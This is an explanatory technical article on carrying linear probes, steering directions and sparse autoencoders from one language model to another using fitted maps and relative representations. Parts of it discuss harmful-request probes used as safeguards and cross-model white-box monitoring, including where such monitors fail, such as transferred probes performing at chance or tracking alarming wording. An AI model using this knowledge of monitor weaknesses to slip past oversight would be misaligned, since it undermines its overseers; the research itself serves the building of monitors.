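# Transferring a learned probe or subspace from one neural network to another

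## Probes, directions and why they do not carry over directly

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from a language model's internal activations, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is true. Probes take very little compute to run because the model has already computed the activations they use, and some companies use them as safeguards in deployed products. But a probe fits only the model it was trained on, called the source model. Transferring a probe means using it on a different model, called the target model. The same problem arises for any other direction researchers find inside a network.

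### The residual stream, probes and steering

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which it updates at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's original encoding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer applies a matrix to the stream to get its input, then adds its output back to the stream. The length of the list is the model's width. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has a width of 4,096, so each token's list is a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

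An auditor could use a linear probe to flag harmful requests. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained one on XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts with alarming words in both classes ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). Tsatsos recorded each prompt's residual stream after one layer, averaged it over the last eight tokens, rescaled each coordinate, and fitted a logistic regression to the results. The regression learns a weight for each coordinate and an offset b. A prompt with activation x gets the score w · x + b, which is the weighted sum of its coordinates plus the offset. A high score means "probably unsafe". Geometrically, the weight vector w is a direction, and the score depends only on how far the activation lies along it.

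The mean difference, a simpler method, also gives a direction. It is the average activation on the unsafe prompts minus the average on the safe prompts. It needs no fitting or tuning, but it ignores how widely activations vary within each class. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares it with the Fisher discriminant, which multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. If the two classes differ equally along two uncorrelated axes, but the within-class variance is nine times as large along the second, the mean difference weights both axes equally, while the discriminant gives the second a ninth of the weight it gives the first. Logistic regression tends towards the discriminant when the classes are roughly bell-shaped with equal spread.

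Tsatsos compared probes for harmful requests with a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. The probes did clearly better on XSTest. On a second set of prompts, their advantage shrank, for some models almost to nothing, and they flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the benign prompts that sound harmful. A "harmful request" direction therefore partly tracks alarming wording, and transferring it to another model transfers that flaw too.

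A direction can also be used to steer a model's behaviour, by adding a vector along that direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Sadeghi and Becker replace the state h with h + a‖h‖w, where w has length one and a sets the strength. The mean difference is a common choice of w, so the same vector can be a probe in one experiment and a steering direction in another.

Sometimes a single direction is not enough to represent a piece of information, and a subspace is needed. A subspace is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a few directions. Two directions, for example, span a plane. Elhage and colleagues argue that layers can keep different kinds of information in separate subspaces of the residual stream, so that they hardly interfere with each other.

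### AUROC and retention

The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one unsafe and one safe prompt are drawn at random, the AUROC is the chance that the probe gives the unsafe one the higher score. A perfect probe gets 1, one that does no better than chance gets 0.5, and one that ranks every pair wrongly gets 0. Some papers multiply by 100. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a constant to all of them does not change it. A transferred probe can therefore rank prompts very well and still flag all of them at its old threshold.

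To judge a carried probe one needs to know what was achievable on the target. The reference is a native probe, which someone trains on the target model itself with target labels. Retention is the share of the native probe's above-chance performance that the carried probe keeps:

retention = (carried AUROC − 0.5) / (native AUROC − 0.5)

With a native AUROC of 0.90 and a carried AUROC of 0.80, retention is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75 per cent. Retention is zero if the carried probe performs at chance and negative if it performs below chance.

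The retention ratio can mislead when the native probe is weak. If the native probe reaches only 0.55 and the carried one 0.53, retention is 60 per cent although neither probe is useful. The ratio also depends on which native probe is used as the reference. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, carried mean-difference probes for truthfulness between models and reached an AUROC of 0.82. That is 86 per cent retention against a native mean-difference probe, but 74 per cent against a native logistic regression, which was the better classifier. Retention figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if their native probes are comparable.

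### Why the coordinates do not match

The most obvious obstacle is that models differ in size. A probe trained on Qwen2.5-Math-7B has 3,584 weights, one for each dimension of that model's activations, but a Llama-3.1-8B activation has 4,096 dimensions, so the dot product is undefined. Models also differ in depth. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-3-12B has 48, and no rule determines which layer of one corresponds to layer 14 of the other. Researchers mostly match layers by relative depth, for example 60 per cent of the way through both models, but this is more a convention than a finding.

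Equal sizes would not help much, because the axes are close to arbitrary. We can apply a rotation Q to a model's residual stream without changing its outputs. Each matrix that writes to the stream now writes the rotated vector, and each matrix that takes input from the stream first undoes the rotation. Every activation h becomes Qh, so the old probe w computes w · Qh instead of w · h. The correct probe for the rotated model is Qw, since (Qw) · (Qh) = w · h. A probe for one model is therefore wrong for the other, even though the two models agree on every text. The size of the error depends on the rotation. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between w and Qw is typically around 1/64, so the old probe is almost perpendicular to the correct one.

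Normalisation, the rescaling that transformers apply to the stream before each layer, is the one step that might invalidate this argument. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, and a rotation does not change that size. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running models with 4-bit numbers, relies on this invariance when it rotates models. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which treats one direction differently from the rest, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite such a model in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

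Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a real model of about 200 million parameters. They multiplied a random rotation into all the relevant matrices and measured the test loss, which had been about 3.02 nats. It rose on average, but by far less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. However, the paper also reports that a few coordinates in trained transformers take values up to 20 times larger than the rest, which should not happen if the axes were wholly arbitrary. The suspected cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, because it rescales each coordinate separately. Some axes are therefore special within a given model, but that gives no reason to expect coordinate 1,000 to mean the same thing in two models.

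*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested whether separately trained models end up with unrelated axes by comparing nine copies of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter research model, trained from different random seeds. The rotation that best aligned one copy with another was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. Steering vectors transferred without alignment pushed the wrong way. A random rotation alone would predict an effect near zero, with either sign, so it does not fully explain the consistent reversal. These models are tiny by present standards, and they share an architecture and training data, unlike larger models from different companies.

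Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that if two models of equal width give identical output scores on every input, and some mild conditions hold, then an invertible affine map connects their final-layer states. Such a map can stretch, shear and shift the space as well as rotate it, and the probe has to change with the coordinates for its scores to stay the same. The exact theorem covers only the last layer of models that behave identically, and no two independently trained models do.

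### The test between Llama and Mistral

Bakker and Louizos (2026) tested this directly in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. Two of their six models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, have the same width (4,096 dimensions) and number of layers (32), so a probe from one can be applied to the other without adjustment.

The safety task is close to the running example, though it concerns the reply and not the request. Each model answered 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and a separate classifier, Llama Guard, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The probes had to predict that label from activations at layer 25. Scores are AUROC on the 0 to 100 scale, averaged over three seeds, with standard errors:

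| Dataset | Llama probe on Mistral | Mistral probe on Llama | Native probes, mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 55.8 ± 4.4 | 48.7 ± 11.4 | 96.5 ± 0.1 |
| Toxic-chat | 49.7 ± 3.6 | 44.4 ± 3.3 | 88.6 ± 0.8 |

The four results for transferred probes average 49.7, where 50 is chance. On trivia questions, where the probes predicted either the model's answer or the correct one, transferred probes averaged 48.0 and native probes averaged 96.6.

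Individual trivia results varied widely, from 19.6 to 69.5. In an auxiliary task, which asked each model to judge its own answer, the average after transfer was 63.9. These results probably don't show that the raw axes agree in any useful sense. When two classes lie far apart, even an arbitrary direction will often separate them somewhat, and it is as likely to do so backwards as forwards. The three seeds change the data but not the two models, so a lucky or unlucky orientation would recur in all three. The experiment covers only this pair of models, so it can't show how other pairs would fare.

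The property was still present in the activations. When Bakker and Louizos described each activation by its distances to a fixed set of shared example texts, three of the four safety results for the same pair rose to between 82 and 90, and only the Mistral probe for BeaverTails stayed below chance on Llama. The other common remedy is to fit a map between the two spaces. An unchanged probe may still work between models derived from the same base, because they start from the same axes.

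### When carrying a probe is worth the trouble

Models are replaced quickly. For each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied, at least two successors appeared within months. Training a new native probe means collecting labelled examples, recording activations, choosing a layer, fitting and validating. Even someone who has a good probe may lack the data to retrain it. Alpman and Altun list the situations in which this may happen: the owner has deleted the original texts, privacy or compliance rules keep them where they are, or they belong to an outside vendor.

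If the labelled texts are available, though, transferring the probe is mostly pointless, because a few hundred examples run through the new model are enough to fit a new one. Alpman and Altun make the same point, and they measured how many labels a probe trained directly on the new model needs to match a transferred one. On tasks like those they tested, someone who can label a hundred prompts has little need of transfer. The new probe needed at most four labels on XSTest, 19 on a set of human judgements about assistant replies, 21 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 57 on a set of competition mathematics problems. When the transferred probe was an average of probes from several source models, the figures rose to 6 on XSTest, 27 on TruthfulQA and more than 64 on the other two.

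Old labels remain valid for a new model only if they describe the text itself, as in "this request is harmful". A label such as "this model's answer was unsafe" describes one model's behavior, so researchers must generate and label new answers for the new model, even if all the original prompts are available. Transfer would save more work in these cases. However, matching two models requires activations from both on the same texts, so the source model must still be available, or someone must have saved its activations.

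### Reading, steering and sameness

A direction can transfer in several senses, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. An auditor who wants a monitor needs to know whether the transferred direction still predicts the property, which AUROC on held-out target examples measures. Someone who wants to control the model needs to know whether adding the direction still changes behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for prediction and steering can differ even within a single model. They tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models, and in 59 of the 60 combinations the best steering direction lay at least as far toward the mean difference as the best probe. A direction can predict a property well by using something that merely accompanies it, and changing that accompanying feature may have little effect on behaviour.

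A transferred direction can separate the classes well in the target network without being the same structure as the target's own direction. If two classes have equal, round scatter and their means lie two standard deviations apart, the ideal direction has an AUROC of 0.92. A direction 30 degrees away still gets 0.89, which is more than 90 per cent retention despite the clear difference in direction. Conversely, a structure may keep its orientation while the activations along it shift, so that the ranking holds but the old alarm threshold fails.

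## Fitting a map between two models

To carry a direction from one model to another, researchers run the same texts through both models, record the activations, and fit a function that predicts the target's activations from the source's. The function is usually a matrix plus an offset. Such a simple function might not work, because a network could encode the same information in many nonlinear ways and still produce the same output. A theorem rules out this possibility for the last layer, under strong assumptions. Researchers usually place probes in the middle layers, where the evidence that simple maps work is empirical.

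### Why a linear map might exist

In their final step, nearly all language models take a vector f(x) for the text so far and a vector g(y) for each token y in the vocabulary, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such models have the same width and give the same probabilities, a single invertible matrix turns the f vectors of one into those of the other.

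The proof is short. Take two tokens, y₁ and y₂. The ratio of their probabilities is the same in both models, and its logarithm is (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x), because the normalising constants cancel. So for every text x,

(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) · f′(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x)

where the primes mark the other model. If the width is d, choose d such pairs of tokens and stack the difference vectors as the columns of two square matrices, L′ and L. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and if both matrices are invertible,

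f′(x) = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ f(x).

The matrix on the right does not depend on x, so it works for every text.

Roeder and colleagues call the invertibility requirement the diversity condition. A model with d dimensions needs at least d + 1 tokens whose vectors point in enough different directions. Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens for 4,096 dimensions, so this condition is easy to meet. The requirement that the two models produce identical probabilities is much harder to meet.

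Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, removed both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. Their invertible linear map connects only the parts of the activations that affect the output probabilities, which have the same dimension in both models even if the widths differ. The rest can differ arbitrarily, even nonlinearly. The title refers to a consequence for linear properties, one of which is close to a probe. Suppose a linear function of a text's activation predicts how the model would answer if the question "Is the text written in English?" were appended. Then the same holds in every model with identical output probabilities, provided the directions involved lie in the part that affects the output. The theorem still requires a shared vocabulary. For it to apply to two separately trained models, both would also have to match the true distribution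 of their training text. Marconato and colleagues point out that this is impossible when some sequences never occur, because a model of this form gives every sequence some probability.

Real models come closest to this at the last layer. Roeder and colleagues ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and compared the models at the last layer and at three earlier ones. They used SVCCA, which keeps the main directions of variation in each model and then finds the pairs of linear readouts, one per model, that correlate most strongly. The correlation was much stronger at the last layer than at the earlier ones. In a separate test with small image models, the correlation rose with the amount of training data and the size of the network.

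A theorem that starts from the outputs alone cannot constrain the middle of a network, because layer 14 could scramble its activations in some invertible way and layer 15 could undo the scrambling, leaving the outputs unchanged. Such theorems are therefore only mildly encouraging for probes. If a linear map relates the middle layers of two models, it has to result from some tendency of training.

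### The platonic argument and the case against it

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that larger models converge on the same statistical picture of the world, whatever kind of data they learn from. The reasoning is that texts and images are both partial views of one underlying reality, and a model that learns more tasks from more data needs to capture more of that reality.

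The main evidence came from counting shared neighbours. The original study took 1,024 captioned images, found each image's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and each caption's ten nearest in a language model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with far more candidates. The image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLlama-3B shared 13.5 per cent of neighbours with 1,024 candidates, but only 0.8 per cent with 15 million. In a small collection, two models can agree on a car's nearest neighbour because there are few other cars. The original study also found that stronger language models agree better with image models, but on reasoning benchmarks that trend levelled off for recent models.

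This mostly weakens the claim about text and images. Pairs of language models, and pairs of image models, kept much more of their agreement as the collection grew. Koepke and colleagues also compared six language models from different families on captions of ImageNet photographs. Within a single class of photograph, the rank correlations between the models' caption distances were 0.94 to 0.98. Captions are a narrow kind of text, but the result is encouraging for mapping one language model onto another. If two models agreed exactly on every distance, a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and a shift would turn one set of activations into the other. A high rank correlation is weaker evidence because it compares only the order of the distances, but it makes a map close to a rotation worth trying.

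According to Koepke and colleagues' summary, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a common measure of overall similarity depends on the size of the network. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence for global convergence, but the agreement between near neighbours remained. A linear map has to fit the whole space, so agreement between near neighbours does not guarantee that one will work.

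Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the similarity of the middle layers in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. They created pairs of artificial languages whose sentences share a high-level abstract structure but use different lower-level rules and symbols. The best possible predictor for such a language uses the observed symbols to infer probabilities for the abstract structure, then uses those probabilities to predict the next symbol. If successive layers carry out these steps, the representations of a sentence and its translation should be most similar in the middle layers. Small eight-layer transformers showed this pattern, including when each language was learned by a separate network.

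In the GPT-2 result, agreement was strongest at the last layer instead. The two findings probably do not conflict, because networks for different languages have to output different symbols, while all GPT-2 models predict the same English tokens.

Doshi and colleagues also distinguish two meanings of "shared representation". Representations are similar if they have the same neighbourhood structure, and aligned if they also use the same coordinates, so that a readout from one works on the other without refitting. In their networks, alignment appeared within a single model when the training data contained enough sentences that mixed the two languages. Nothing comparable makes two separately trained models use the same coordinates, so a fitted map has to align them.

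### Matching texts, tokens and layers

All the methods below start from anchor examples, which need no labels. If two models share a tokenizer, each token of a text gives a pair of activations. Models from different families split text differently, so Sadeghi and Becker use only the activation at the last token, as do Alpman and Altun. This gives one pair per text. Sadeghi and Becker got a second pair from each Wikipedia sentence by also using its first half.

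The next step is to choose which layers to pair. Alpman and Altun fix a relative depth f in advance and use layer round(f × L) − 1 in a model with L layers, counting from zero. With f = 0.6, that is layer 18 in a 32-layer model and layer 28 in a 48-layer model. Choosing the layer that gives the best probe on the target would require target labels, and fixing the depth avoids this. Doshi and colleagues' synthetic networks offer some theoretical support for the convention, since extra layers stretched the same pattern of similarity over a greater depth.

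In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fix a layer in the smaller model, compute its SVCCA correlation with every layer of the larger one on a small sample of tokens, and pair it with the layer that has the highest correlation. This needs no labels either. For Gemma-2, a family of open models from Google, this method paired layer 20 of 26 in the 2-billion-parameter model with layer 33 of 42 in the 9-billion one, almost the same relative depth. For two small Pythia models, however, it paired layer 3 of 6 with layer 4 of 12, which is halfway through one model and a third of the way through the other.

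### Ridge regression

The most direct method is to predict the target's activation from the source's by linear regression. Write h_A and h_B for the source and target activations on the same text. The map is h_B ≈ M h_A + b, where M has one row per target dimension and one column per source dimension. Sadeghi and Becker choose M and b to minimise

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²

where the sum runs over the anchors and ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M. To solve it, subtract each model's mean activation and put the results in two matrices, A and B, with one row per anchor. Then

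M = BᵀA (AᵀA + αI)⁻¹

and b is the target's mean minus M times the source's mean.

The penalty α prevents overfitting. When Llama-3.1-8B is the source, each target coordinate depends on 4,096 unknown weights. With 600 anchors and no penalty, infinitely many maps would fit perfectly, and most would be useless on new text. As a side effect, the penalty nearly removes the source's principal axes along which the anchor activations vary little. If the squared anchor activations along an axis add up to s², ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weights for that axis by s²/(s² + α), so it leaves axes with a lot of variation almost unchanged.

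Sadeghi and Becker fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia and chose α on 3,200 others. The maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in the target's activations on new neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the question-and-answer pairs and reviews used to test directions.

The reverse map, from target to source, needs its own regression because it is not the inverse of M, which does not exist when the widths differ. Even in one dimension, the slopes of the two regressions multiply to the squared correlation rather than one. In that case, if each map explained half the variance, a round trip would halve an activation.

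### Affine stitches

Chen and colleagues train both maps together and penalise this failure directly. They call the maps stitches. One goes up from the smaller model A to the larger model B, and the other goes down:

up(h_A) = M h_A + b
down(h_B) = N h_B + c

For each token, the loss is the sum of four squared errors, each averaged over coordinates:

‖up(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖down(h_B) − h_A‖² + β‖down(up(h_A)) − h_A‖² + β‖up(down(h_B)) − h_B‖²

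The first two terms penalize each map's error in predicting the other model's activation. The β terms penalize the difference between an activation and its reconstruction after being mapped to the other model and back. Chen and colleagues found that β = 1 worked well. The last term generally can't reach zero, because mapping from the wider model to the narrower one discards dimensions.

The loss contains only reconstruction errors. Training on next-token prediction would be closer to the goal but would require computing gradients through the remaining layers of both models, and the reconstruction loss worked well enough. Chen and colleagues fitted the maps by gradient descent on 180,000 samples of web text. The two models in each pair came from the same family and had the same tokenizer.

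### Procrustes

A regression can stretch the space as much as it likes. The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections, which leave all lengths and angles intact. With the means already subtracted, it looks for the orthogonal matrix Q that brings Q h_A closest to h_B. The squared error for one anchor is

‖h_B‖² + ‖h_A‖² − 2 h_B · Q h_A

and only the last term depends on Q, so the task is to make h_B · Q h_A as large as possible in total. A singular value decomposition does this in four steps:

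1. Subtract each model's mean activation over the anchors to get A and B.
2. Compute the cross-covariance C = BᵀA.
3. Decompose it as C = U S Vᵀ, where U and V have orthonormal columns and S is diagonal with no negative entries.
4. Set Q = U Vᵀ.

The total agreement is then the sum of the entries of S, and no other orthogonal matrix can exceed it.

The same steps work for unequal widths if U and V keep only as many columns as the narrower model has dimensions. Q embeds the source's space in a wider target without distorting it, but has to drop some source dimensions if the target is narrower. In the narrower case, Q still gives the largest total agreement but no longer exactly the smallest squared error, because dropping dimensions changes the length of Q h_A. Sadeghi and Becker use this form as a control. Because Q carries no information about scale, they rescale every transferred direction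 to length one.

The number of anchors also limits the map. Alpman and Altun used 600 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Subtracting the mean makes the 600 activations sum to zero, so they span at most 599 dimensions and Q has a rank of at most 599. The map discards any part of a probe outside that span. In a 4,096-dimensional model, a random direction would keep only about 38 per cent of its length. A real probe should lose less, because activations concentrate in relatively few directions, and the anchors and the probe's training texts both tend to vary along those directions. Ridge regression has the same limit because its formula also contains the product BᵀA.

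Having so few anchors also allows a smaller computation. Alpman and Altun first express each model's activations in the space that the anchors span, so they decompose a 600 × 600 matrix instead of one with thousands of rows and columns. They then translate the result back to the original space.

Procrustes generally fits the anchors less closely than a regression does, because it is more constrained. In Alpman and Altun's tests, however, probes transferred better with Procrustes.

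### Nonlinear maps and several layers at once

Some researchers have tried more flexible functions, such as autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then expands it again. For transfer, it can compress the source model's activation and expand the code into the target model's activation. Sadeghi and Becker cite two 2025 studies, by Bello and colleagues and by Oozeer and colleagues, that between them used affine maps and autoencoders to transfer steering vectors across model sizes and families.

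If the map F is nonlinear, adding δ to an activation h changes the output by F(h + δ) − F(h), which depends on h. A steering vector then has a different counterpart for every token, and anyone who wants one fixed vector has to average over texts or accept an approximation. A probe can still work if each target activation is mapped back to the source model and scored there, but the scoring is no longer a single dot product on the target activation.

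A many-to-many layer map avoids choosing a pair of layers. It predicts each layer of one model from several layers of the other, with a separate matrix for each combination. This makes sense if, for example, a computation that takes one layer in the source takes three in the target. A probe on source layer k then becomes a set of probes, one for each target layer that the reverse map uses to predict layer k, and their scores are summed. However, the map has many more weights to fit from the same anchors. Steering is also more complicated, because changing the activations at one source layer changes all later source layers too, and the input to a map that uses several of these layers must include those changes.

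### The two transfer rules

Once a linear map exists, a probe and a steering direction pass through it differently.

Adding a steering vector δ moves the source model's activation from h_A to h_A + δ. The mapped activation then moves from M h_A + b to M h_A + Mδ + b, a change of Mδ. So multiplying a steering vector by M transfers it to the target model, and the offset b cancels.

A probe w gives a source activation the score w · h_A. On the target, only h_B is available, so the score has to go through the reverse map, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. Substituting gives

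w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c.

The probe on the target is therefore Nᵀw, the transpose of the reverse map applied to w. The constant w · c shifts all scores equally, which changes the alarm threshold but not the AUROC. Chen and colleagues give both rules, and Sadeghi and Becker adopt them.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let M = diag(2, 0.5), with inverse N = diag(0.5, 2). Mapping the vector (1, 1) as a steering direction uses M and gives (2, 0.5), while mapping it as a probe uses N and gives (0.5, 2). The cosine between the two results is 2/4.25, or about 0.47, so they are about 62 degrees apart.

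Carrying a probe over incorrectly can reverse a ranking. Suppose two texts have source activations (3, 1) and (1, 4), which the probe (1, 1) scores as 4 and 5. Their target activations are (6, 0.5) and (2, 2), and the correctly carried probe (0.5, 2) again gives 4 and 5. The incorrect vector (2, 0.5) gives 12.25 and 5, which reverses their order.

When N is the exact inverse of M, the dot product of the carried probe and the carried steering vector equals the original one, so adding the steering vector raises the probe's score by the same amount in both models. In the example, that amount is 2. The identifiability theorem contains the same two rules. Marconato and colleagues show that if two models have equal width and a matrix M relates their text vectors, the inverse transpose of M relates their token vectors, up to a common shift. A difference between two token vectors is in effect a probe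 for which of those tokens comes next.

If the map is a pure rotation Q, its inverse equals its transpose, so Nᵀ = Q and both rules give Qw. The difference between the rules therefore depends on how unevenly the map stretches the space. With M = diag(10, 0.1), the cosine in the example would be 0.02.

Sadeghi and Becker checked this with their ridge maps by deliberately transferring probes under the steering rule. In the four cases with Gemma as the target, retention was 86 to 91 per cent under the probe rule and between −10 and 17 per cent under the steering rule. When either of the other two models was the target, retention under the steering rule was still 62 to 87 per cent. Using the probe rule on steering directions transferred from Gemma ruined them. Gemma's activations probably vary much more along some directions than along others, which would make any regression into or out of it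 stretch unevenly. Procrustes gives the same vector under both rules, so it removes this source of error.

### What stitched models lose

A map can have a low squared error and still lose information that the target model uses. Chen and colleagues tested for this by building hybrids, which run the first part of one model, map its residual stream, and compute the prediction with the later layers of the other model. The table gives the average next-token loss on new web text, in nats, where lower is better. The percentages compare each hybrid with the unmodified model that supplies its later layers.

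| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) |

Because the loss is logarithmic, the percentages understate how much the predictions worsen. Going from Gemma-2-2B into the 9B model adds 0.92 nats, so the hybrid's probability for the correct token is, on geometric average, about 2.5 times lower than the 9B model's. In the reverse direction, the factor is 1.23.

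Chen and colleagues describe the weaker model as the bottleneck. This fits GPT-2, where the hybrid that starts in the small model scores 3.08, almost the same as the small model alone. It does not fully explain the Gemma result, where the hybrid scores 3.28, worse than the 2B model's 2.52 alone. Part of that gap must come from the map, or from later layers receiving activations unlike those they had in training.

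The smaller model's width limits what a linear map can transfer, however much anchor data is used to fit it. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so a linear map from the first to the second reaches a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. Steering vectors from the small model can't reach the remaining 1,280 or more. The same limit applies to probes, because Nᵀw also lies in a subspace of at most 2,304 dimensions. A single direction needs only one dimension, so it may lie within the reachable subspace. But if the larger model represents a distinction outside that subspace, the transferred direction will miss it.

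Chen and colleagues also measured round trips, which indicate roughly how much the missing dimensions matter. Mapping the 9B model's activations into the 2B model's space and back raised the 9B model's loss by 13 per cent. The increase was 1.4 per cent for GPT-2 medium and 4.7 per cent for the larger Pythia model. Round trips that began in the smaller model raised its loss by less than 1 per cent in all three families. The smaller space therefore preserves most of the information the larger models need for prediction, though clearly not all of it in Gemma.

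### Carrying a whole sparse autoencoder

Researchers often want to transfer thousands of directions at once, such as those in a sparse autoencoder. Unlike the autoencoder maps above, a sparse autoencoder works within one model. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whose entries are called features. For each feature, the encoder has a direction that detects it and the decoder has a direction that writes it back. The encoder directions act as probes and the decoder directions as steering vectors, so the probe transfer rule applies to the encoder and the steering vector rule to the decoder.

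Chen and colleagues used the stitch to map the larger model's activations into a smaller model's activation space, applied the smaller model's sparse autoencoder, and mapped the result back. Because both maps are affine, these steps combine into a new sparse autoencoder for the larger model. Each encoder direction e becomes Nᵀe, each decoder direction d becomes Md, and the offsets go into the bias terms.

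Without further training, the transferred autoencoders gave mediocre results. The Gemma autoencoder left 21 per cent of the variance unexplained in its own model and 42 per cent in the larger one. The unexplained share rose from 11 to 39 per cent for GPT-2 and from 17 to 52 per cent for Pythia. Replacing the larger Pythia model's activations with the transferred autoencoder's reconstruction raised its loss by 2.16 nats, whereas the original autoencoder raised the smaller model's loss by 0.36. Part of the reason is that the transferred features all lie in a subspace whose dimension is at most the smaller model's width.

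The transferred autoencoder weights worked better as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, an autoencoder initialised with them reached about 90 per cent explained variance with 30 to 50 per cent less computation than one initialised with random weights, including the computation used to fit the stitch. Fitting the stitch took only about 1 per cent as much computation as a full training run. The saving depends on already having a trained autoencoder for the smaller model, and for small dictionaries it was less than the computation used to fit the stitch.

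Chen and colleagues compared how well structural and semantic features transferred. To tell the two apart, they had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version and semantic if it was active on only some. They scored transfer by correlating each feature's estimated influence on the next token in the two models. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or badly. A direction for harmful requests is presumably semantic, so a map's average quality would be a poor guide to how well that direction transfers.

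Small sets of transferred features also worked as probes. Chen and colleagues picked the 1 to 50 features that best separated two classes in Pythia-70M, fitted a classifier to them, and reused it on the 160M model. They tested this on eight classification datasets, and on most of them the classifier did clearly better than a probe on random features. It did poorly on the datasets for programming code and language identification, but refitting it on the same transferred features fixed this. An ordinary linear probe from the 70M model, applied to mapped activations without refitting, was nearly as accurate as one trained on the 160M model. The models in all of these pairs share a family, a tokenizer and training data, which should make them easier to map than models from different companies.

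## Using shared examples as common coordinates

A fitted map connects only two models, so every new pair needs its own. Researchers can avoid this by describing activations in terms that mean the same thing in every model. They choose a list of anchor examples, run them through each model, and replace each activation with a list of its similarities to the anchors' activations in that model. With 300 anchors, any text becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the model's width, and the seventh number is always the similarity to the seventh anchor. A probe trained on the source model's lists can be applied unchanged to the target model's lists.

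### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues introduced this method in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). They trained the same small autoencoder several times on images of handwritten digits, encoding each image as two numbers so that they could plot the results. Each run arranged the digits in nearly the same pattern but rotated or reflected it differently, so the coordinates changed while the distances and angles between images stayed nearly the same.

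If e(x) is the activation for input x and a₁ to a_k are the anchors, the relative representation of x is

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k)))

A cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, so rotating the whole space, reflecting it, or multiplying every vector by the same number leaves r(x) unchanged. Moschella and colleagues assume that separately trained networks differ only in these ways.

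One test of relative representations used FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of English word vectors trained on different text, with 300 random words as anchors and about 20,000 shared words. A word's raw vectors in the two sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, while its relative representations had 0.86. With relative representations, a word's closest match in the other set was nearly always the same word.

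They also trained a classifier on relative representations from an English language model to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, then gave it representations from separate Spanish, French and Japanese models. Translated reviews served as the anchors. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90 in English, 83 in Spanish, 78 in French and 66 in Japanese. With raw activations, the three foreign scores were between 44 and 54. On ImageNet, where the classifier chooses among 1,000 kinds of object, swapping the image model lowered the score much more. One classifier scored 79 with the network it was trained on and 31 to 48 with three others. This suggests that the angles agree across networks well enough for coarse distinctions but less well for fine ones.

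### A worked example with three anchors

Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and gives three anchors the activations a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (−1, −1). Two other texts have the activations x = (3, 4) and y = (1, 3). Since x has length 5, its cosines with the anchors are 3/5, 4/5 and −7/(5√2).

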